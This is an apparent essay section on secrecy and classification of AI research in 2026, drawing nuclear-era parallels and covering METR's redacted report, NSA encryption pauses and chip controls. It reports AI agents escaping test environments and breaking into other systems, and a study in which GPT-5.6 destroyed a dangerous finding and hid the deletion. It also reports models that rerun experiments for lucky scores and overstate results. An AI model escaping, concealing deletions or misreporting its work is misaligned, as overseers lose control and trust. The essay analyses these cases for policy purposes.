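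OpenAI then put a similar model, GPT-5.5, on general sale while Mythos was still restricted. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. GPT-5.5 was only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out attacks. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests instead of limiting who could use the model.

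On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had therefore delayed general access for about two months, and for part of that time customers could get much the same ability from a competitor. The delay still gave the selected organisations a head start and probably lost Anthropic some sales, so it is better evidence of voluntary restraint than the company's silence about training methods.

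### METR's assessment and the missing evidence

METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw employee surveys, results for unreleased models, and figures on computing and staffing. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

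Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and list the kinds of evidence affected.

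Anthropic's reason is plausible. Competitors could use data on which uses of AI speed up research most to decide where to spend their money. If faster AI development is dangerous, keeping that data secret reduces the danger, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Withholding the data is therefore weak evidence of what the company would do if safety conflicted with profit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as a public substitute for a stronger private argument. METR described it more cautiously, acknowledging that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. Outside readers cannot judge which description is more accurate.

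In its public summary of an earlier report, Anthropic left out its doubt about the central estimate. It told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic also put the central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

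That doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

### Few developers, but strong reasons to continue

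The number of companies at the frontier is small enough for an agreement. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models of only four companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) for its first Frontier Risk Report. Four organisations could negotiate more easily than the scattered laboratories that Szilard tried to reach by letter.

Keeping a training method secret, however, depends on every employee who knows it. California, where several of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. As an invented example, suppose 500 people at one company know a method, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of taking it to a rival in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 per cent. If each person's chance is 0.5 per cent, the chance that nobody does falls to about 8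 per cent.

Profit makes withholding easier and forgoing harder. In the decision rule for restraint, V stood for the credit a scientist gives up by staying silent. A company that keeps a training method secret gives up almost nothing, so even a small danger is reason enough for secrecy. If the same company refuses to sell a new capability, V is the revenue it loses, which a competitor may collect instead. Companies can therefore be very secretive about how they build dangerous systems while still building and selling them.

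AI developers do sometimes pause training. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI did so in September 2026, for the second time in three months, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. A company protects itself by pausing after an accident, but a general slowdown would work only if its competitors joined in. Physicists had the same difficulty in 1939, when the Paris group refused to withhold its fission results.

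### How far behind are the followers?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in the spring of 2026, it estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer. DeepSeek is one of several developers that publish their models' weights, and nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. A company that withholds a dangerous capability can therefore expect a similar one to become freely and permanently available within months. Barnett and Scher warn that such releases would greatly increase the risk from malicious users, for example by helping them develop biological weapons.

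A leader that speeds up on its own could make the gap longer. Suppose a follower is g months behind and keeps progressing at the old pace, while the leader moves s times as fast. After t months, the time the follower needs to match the leader's newest model is

lag = g + (s − 1) × t.

If the leader starts six months ahead and moves twice as fast as the follower, its lead grows to 18 months after a year. At 1.4 times the follower's pace, it grows to about 11 months. Secrecy about how AI speeds up research would then matter more than secrecy about any single model, which supports Anthropic's reason for the cuts. But the calculation assumes that the follower gets no faster. DeepSeek and others can also use AI in their research, and they can learn from products the leader sells.

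The longer lag would make restraint easier only if the leader used the time for safety work. A company with an 18-month lead could delay a release and stay ahead, whereas one with a three-month lead could hardly do so. METR's measurements cover only one company's pace, so they do not show whether its lead over others is growing.

### The government as a temporary gatekeeper

AI research has no gatekeeper comparable to John Tate at the *Physical Review*. Companies publish on their own websites and decide what to leave out. Outside evaluators may need a company's approval to publish their assessment of it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary. The reviewers of 1940 also had interests at stake, since several were doing uranium research, but they did not review criticism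 of themselves.

The US government briefly controlled the release of two models. In June it used an export-control directive to have Fable 5 withdrawn from public access (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The news site Forkast attributes the decision to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, and reports that the controls ended on 1 July after negotiations. According to TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？*, the government also required OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. About 20 organisations got it on 26 June and everyone else on 9 July.

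These interventions lasted only weeks, and the standard for them was unclear. Forkast points out that GPT-5.6 went on general release even though British tests suggested its jailbreaks might be more serious than those in Fable 5. The government controlled access to finished models, but it did not stop either company from using them internally or require anyone to submit research papers for review.

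### Can AI rediscover a secret training method?

If a rival could ask its own AI to reinvent a withheld method, secrecy would achieve very little. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's October 2026 test of this possibility. The researchers chose a recent technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper describing it, 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and no internet access. Each model had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

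Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower. After correcting for that, Epoch AI put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not improve performance at all. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated the results.

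Newer models that probably knew the technique from their training data also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up. Fable 5 itself fell short even when the researchers gave it the paper. For these models, at least, knowing the idea was not enough to make it work, just as knowing the principle of a centrifuge is not enough to build one.

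Prime Intellect, an AI company, got a similar result when it had agents without internet access try to improve a training process. None found a fundamentally new method, and their best ingredients resembled published ones. Both tests suggest that a secret training method is fairly safe from being rediscovered by AI working alone. They are much weaker evidence that it is safe from a real competitor, which would have human researchers directing the AI and could succeed with a different method. Epoch AI also tested only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that the models are improving quickly.

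AI's attacks on ciphers showed that it is already a strong rival to researchers in mathematics, where a proof can be checked and needs no expensive training runs. The mathematician Terence Tao worries that this will make researchers secretive. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in September, Tao wrote that "even the rumor of someone working on a problem" can now set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first. Researchers may therefore have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions, which he thinks would seriously damage the field in the long term.

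Tao describes an incentive for secrecy that comes from wanting credit rather than wanting to prevent harm, and he doesn't measure whether mathematicians' behaviour has changed. But the structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed greatly overestimated their risk of being beaten to a result, so fear alone could be enough to make mathematicians keep their work secret.

### What AI agents do with dangerous findings

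As AI systems do more research, they may be the first to see a dangerous result. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *GPT-5.6 won’t be Oppenheimer*, tested what four models would do in that position. They told each model that it was an autonomous research agent and had verified a finding that no human could make in a lifetime. They also told it that it had to report its progress to an organisation in a single message, and that such reports often leaked to the military. The prompt described the finding but never called it dangerous.

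Each report had to cover one main finding and two or three ordinary ones from mathematics, biology or physics. The researchers tried eight main findings in each field, five of which could be used for both good and harm. One was a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93 per cent of its reports. In 57 per cent of the trials, it also deleted the result without mentioning it. In one mathematics trial, it erased the factoring proof, of which no other copy existed, and then sent a report that covered just the ordinary findings. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 rarely deleted anything and always reported it when they did.

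The 93 per cent figure is a poor guide to ordinary research because the scenario was unusually favourable to withholding the result. The models had no career to advance, and they had been told that nobody else could find the result and that the military might get it. A careful human scientist following the decision rule might also have withheld it. The findings were invented, and a model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested.

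Even so, deleting a result is different from withholding it. Szilard's reactor paper stayed at the *Physical Review*, where others could decide later whether to print it. If an agent destroys a method of breaking codes, nobody can use it to warn the people who rely on those codes. If the agent also hides the deletion, its developers cannot tell a cautious model from a faulty one. The other three models left the decision about what to do with the result to people, which is safer as long as those people can be trusted with it.

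### Should outsiders be able to see inside the companies?

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights. A thief who copied them could run the model without the company's monitoring and share it with anyone. Secrecy about methods is also useful if it keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it benefits the company even if it doesn't.

*When it Comes to AI, What We Don't Know Can Hurt Us* (Bengio and Stix, 2025) describes private development inside companies as a serious threat to society in its own right. Events in 2026 lent this warning some support. Gioino reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both running models without some of their usual safeguards when those models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, concluded that companies' published safety tests may not represent how they use the models internally. "We can't trust them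 completely to tell us about the safety of models," he said.

With access to internal models at four companies, METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Outsiders could not have established this from the public products. They could also have misjudged the pace of progress. Results for unreleased models rule out the argument that Mythos was a single jump and that progress has otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz notes that one could still make this argument from the public models alone.

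Secrecy between countries may also lead rivals to assume the worst about each other's progress, as the Allies did about the German bomb. Barnett and Scher discuss a situation in which governments deter each other from racing ahead by threatening to sabotage AI projects. This would require security good enough to keep criminals out but weak enough to let rival governments see each other's progress.

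Separating the kinds of information resolves much of this disagreement. The public can learn that a model escaped from a test without seeing its weights. Disclosure is harder when the evidence of risk also reveals a method, as Anthropic said was true of METR's report. Letting a trusted evaluator see such evidence helps only if the evaluator can report unwelcome conclusions, and METR's access depends on companies inviting it back. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for permitting the investigation and accepted the cuts in return for it, wants Congress to obtain the full report. That would let elected officials examine the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

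## Should governments classify dangerous AI research?

Classifying AI research broadly, on the model of American nuclear secrecy, would face a serious constitutional obstacle in the United States, and the secrets would probably leak. There is a stronger case for briefly keeping particular results secret, such as a way to break encryption that people still use. By early December 2026 the US government had not publicly classified private AI research as a category, but it had asked three leading companies to stop some work on encryption and was considering formal rules. Controls on computer chips are easier to enforce than secrecy about ideas, though better training methods gradually make the controls less effective.

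### The proposal

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) sets out how classification could work under American law, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. If chips are the fissile material of the future, Mark and Scher write, "algorithmic advances are the nuclear science." They call classification a sound policy but do not ask lawmakers to put it ahead of other measures.

The proposed classification system would cover discoveries that make more capable models possible, whether a university or a company made them. Congress would authorise certain agencies to decide which kinds of research to classify, and researchers could publish classified findings only after the government declassified them. The aim is to keep dangerous methods from criminals and rival states, and to stop anyone from building a superhuman AI that nobody can control.

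Anyone who published classified AI research would face much the same consequences as someone who leaked other classified information. Prosecutors usually charge leakers under the Espionage Act, even when the leak includes nuclear secrets, but they often avoid a trial because it could reveal more secrets. Agencies then punish the leaker internally. That deters officials who can lose their jobs or security clearances, but an academic with no government job or clearance would have less to fear.

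Mark and Scher leave open which methods an agency should classify, which may be the hardest part to decide. Restricted Data is defined by its subject, nuclear weapons and the materials for them, but training methods can't be defined this way because the same technique can make a model better at both medicine and hacking. A broad definition would cover much of computer science, while a narrow one would soon be out of date.

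Agencies would struggle to keep up with AI research. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required clear authority from Congress before an agency regulates a question of great economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law gives any agency the power to classify AI research. Even with a new law, a major rule normally goes through a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take eight months after drafting, whereas DeepSeek said it was only three to six months behind the best models. Mark and Scher therefore want Congress to exempt AI rules from these steps. That would save time, but it would also remove the public comment period, when outside scientists could point out that a definition covers harmless work.

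### The NSA asks companies to stop

The clearest case of the US government restricting AI research concerns codebreaking. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

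VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, cites a more specific Reuters report of 6 December, which said all three had paused, Anthropic since October and Google since November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive codebreaking work in the AI industry, limit how far commercial users could search for weaknesses in encryption, and let the agency see significant findings first.

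The last of these resembles the voluntary review that the NSA arranged with academic cryptographers in 1981, but the cryptographers could refuse to take part. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) says the agency directed the companies to limit their research, rather than asking them to, and that the restrictions would cut academics off from AI tools for studying encryption. It also notes that the NSA's legal authority is unclear. The difference between a request and an order matters because, if a company agrees to a request, there is no order to challenge in court.

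On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA had already published a warning and guidance on upgrading. The companies and the government disclosed the danger but withheld the method, as Google had done with its quantum circuits in March. But if both companies found the same weaknesses, a third group could probably find them too.

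Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that limiting the search for flaws would leave consumers, businesses and the government itself more exposed. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports similar opposition from large companies and independent experts. Their objection is strongest against a general ban, which would have kept Claude from finding the flaw in HAWK before anybody depended on it. It is weaker against a short delay while people replace a broken system. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so if it learned of every flaw first, it would sometimes have a reason to leave one unrepaired.

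VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These measures restrict products but do not stop researchers from publishing papers.

The White House Accord of September 2026 does not appear to restrict publication. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Even then, audits would have the opposite effect of classification, because they would let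 more people see inside the companies.

### Prior restraint and the Bernstein case

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from printing the leaked Pentagon Papers. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that the government can block publication only if publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The papers were already classified when the newspaper got them, so the government could not stop a journal from printing AI research just by classifying it, without also persuading a judge.

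The US government won a prior restraint against *The Progressive* in 1979, but no higher court reviewed the decision, and the government had plain evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

The government has had more evidence since AI models broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. But a new training method can't cause such harm until somebody trains a model with it and then misuses the model or loses control of it. A working attack on encryption in use would come closer to meeting the test of immediate damage. However, the companies said their discoveries posed no immediate threat, which would make it harder for the government to argue that publishing them would.

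In the 1990s, US courts considered whether computer code counts as speech. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. The government required him to get a licence under the export law that an NSA employee had cited against a cryptography symposium in 1977. Bernstein argued that he could not teach his algorithm, discuss it at conferences or publish it in journals. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In 1999, by Mark and Scher's account, an appeals court did not extend the same protection to object code, the version that instructs a machine.

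The dispute ended before it reached the Supreme Court, and the ruling does not bind other courts. Judges have since paid more attention to what a program does, and have often let the government regulate it. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of illegally exporting software that simulated nuclear reactors argued that code is speech, but a court upheld his indictment.

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, which are closer to object code, because people don't discuss the individual numbers. They expect university research to get more protection than corporate research. The Constitution would therefore protect scientific papers most, though classification is meant to control them, and weights least, though a thief could use them immediately.

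This makes it easier to require a licence for releasing a model than to forbid a paper. Courts accept licensing of speech if the rules are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them and the government has to justify a refusal. The government can also make secrecy a condition of employment or funding, as the United States did with its bomb scientists. The NSA's proposed clearances would introduce part of that system. But if the government required a clearance for privately funded research, it would be deciding who may do the work, and a court might well treat that as a restraint too.

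### Would the secrets leak?

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, doubts that secrecy could protect a lead for long. He estimates that key ideas from the American and British projects leaked roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. By September 1941, a spy in a minister's office had sent Moscow a summary of the two-month-old British bomb report. About two years after the Berkeley discovery, Soviet intelligence learned that reactors could make plutonium for bombs.

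Ord expects AI developers with security as good as Los Alamos's to leak ideas at a similar rate. He opposes the plan to build powerful AI first and then use the time gained through secrecy to make it safe. He argues that rivals would be so close behind that safety research has to proceed alongside development.

Secrecy protects an idea only until somebody leaks it or a rival finds it independently, whichever happens first:

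protected time = min(time to leak, time to rediscovery).

Suppose rivals would need six months to rediscover a training method. If the method leaks after two months, secrecy delays them by two months, but even if it takes two years to leak, the delay is only six months. Better security is therefore most useful for ideas that are hard to rediscover.

The main objection, which Ord acknowledges, is that only the Soviet Union spied this successfully and that its circumstances were unusual. It had networks of communist sympathisers abroad, and the United States, then its ally, was openly sending it industrial information. He suspects that a belief in open technology could motivate leakers as communist sympathies did. Mark and Scher mention a recent leak that needed no foreign spy network. In 2023, secret American assessments of the war in Ukraine circulated in Discord chat rooms, and the leaker,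 Jack Teixeira, later pleaded guilty.

A better reply to Ord is that a country can have an idea long before it can use it. The Soviet Union had a stolen design for the American bomb in 1945 but did not test a copy until 1949. By Ord's figures, scientific work made up 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost and the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford made up 80 per cent. Leaked ideas would be more useful to AI companies today, though, because those just behind the leaders already have data centres and trained staff and could try a new method within weeks.

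Classifying research after publication can also show rivals which parts matter. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed the sentence from the next release, but Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realized from the omission that the problem was important. An agency that ordered a journal to withdraw an AI paper would give its rivals the same kind of hint, and they can now use software to compare versions.

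### Deliberation and trust between states

Zaidi and Dafoe argued in 2021 that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation and undermine the trust that states need to cooperate, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works. They studied the years just after the Second World War, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities. They list excessive secrecy among the reasons support for the plan faded, along with growing hostility between the powers, American domestic politics and concerns about sovereignty.

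The plan failed for so many reasons that nobody can say it would have succeeded with less secrecy. Another work in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and openness would not have removed that suspicion.

The evidence about deliberation is stronger. After Roosevelt decided to leave nuclear policy to a small political committee, his science adviser Vannevar Bush told the atomic scientists not to consider or discuss it. Ord thinks this was a serious mistake, because the scientists were doing much of the best thinking on the subject. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 others on the project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb without first giving Japan a chance to surrender on published terms. The petition had to go through officials and never reached him.

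Governments can keep methods secret and still involve scientists in policy. Ord suggests that governments commission scientists' advice without being obliged to follow it. But many of the people best able to judge an AI risk work at universities, at rival companies or abroad. A government that gave clearances only to its own advisers would lose some of its most useful critics, and other countries would have to guess what the secret research had found.

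### Is AI enough like nuclear technology?

Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone. But the heads of private companies decide when to release an AI model, and the harm comes later, when other people misuse it. She quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of a generally usable capability. She still finds the comparison helpful as a warning against giving one person so much power.

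Other critics in Hatz's review stress that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI is useful throughout the economy. This is a strong objection to classification in particular. An American who could not read about implosion in 1946 lost very little, but classifying an efficient training method could keep it from hospitals and small firms as well as from criminals. Gross's study of wartime patents also shows that secrecy can hold back later invention.

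Private ownership also makes AI research difficult to classify. Unlike the bomb scientists, most AI researchers do not work for the US government, and some of the best are in other countries, where an American classification order would have no force.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful because of the differences between the two cases. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, we can learn from working out why. Nuclear history also provides concepts for describing rivalry between states and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. She is right about historical research, but her defence does not cover Mark and Scher's proposal. She distinguishes these uses from copying a policy directly, which requires the two technologies to be much more alike than they do, and a version of the Atomic Energy Act for AI comes close to a direct copy.

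### Controlling chips instead of ideas

Governments have found nuclear materials easier to control than nuclear ideas, and that lesson does carry over to AI. Several researchers in Hatz's review want to treat advanced computer chips like nuclear materials. Chips are physical objects, and only a few companies can make the best ones, so governments can restrict who buys them in a way they can't with data and algorithms. Mark and Scher note that computer hardware also falls outside the First Amendment, so chip controls avoid the constitutional problem.

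| | Training methods | Model weights | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Classify research | License the release of models | Restrict sales and monitor use |
| First Amendment obstacle | Severe | Probably small | None |
| How easily others can copy it | Easily, from a paper or from memory | Easily, once they have the file | With great difficulty |
| What defeats the control | A leak or rediscovery | Theft, or a similar release abroad | Smuggling, or methods that need fewer chips |

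Chips are central to what Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide if governments agree to. Monitoring these chips could also help countries trust such an agreement, since inspectors could count machines without learning how anyone trains a model.

Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Nuclear weapons also have no close equivalent to published model weights, which let other people run a model without the enormous number of chips used to train it.

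Progress in training methods is the other weakness. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and that better methods divide the number needed by e every year. After t years, the number is

10,000 / eᵗ.

If e is 3, about 1,100 chips are enough after two years and about 120 after four. Governments can watch for a purchase of 10,000 chips, but they could easily miss one of 120. If secrecy held outsiders' progress to e = 1.5, they would still need about 2,000 chips after four years. These figures are invented, but they show how secrecy about methods could keep chip controls effective for longer.

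This is a better argument for classification than the nuclear precedent alone, and it suggests a narrower target than all dangerous AI research. An agency could focus on methods that sharply reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability. These are also the methods that companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep secret, so a law would make the most difference when a developer intended to publish them, which is also when the First Amendment protects the developer most.
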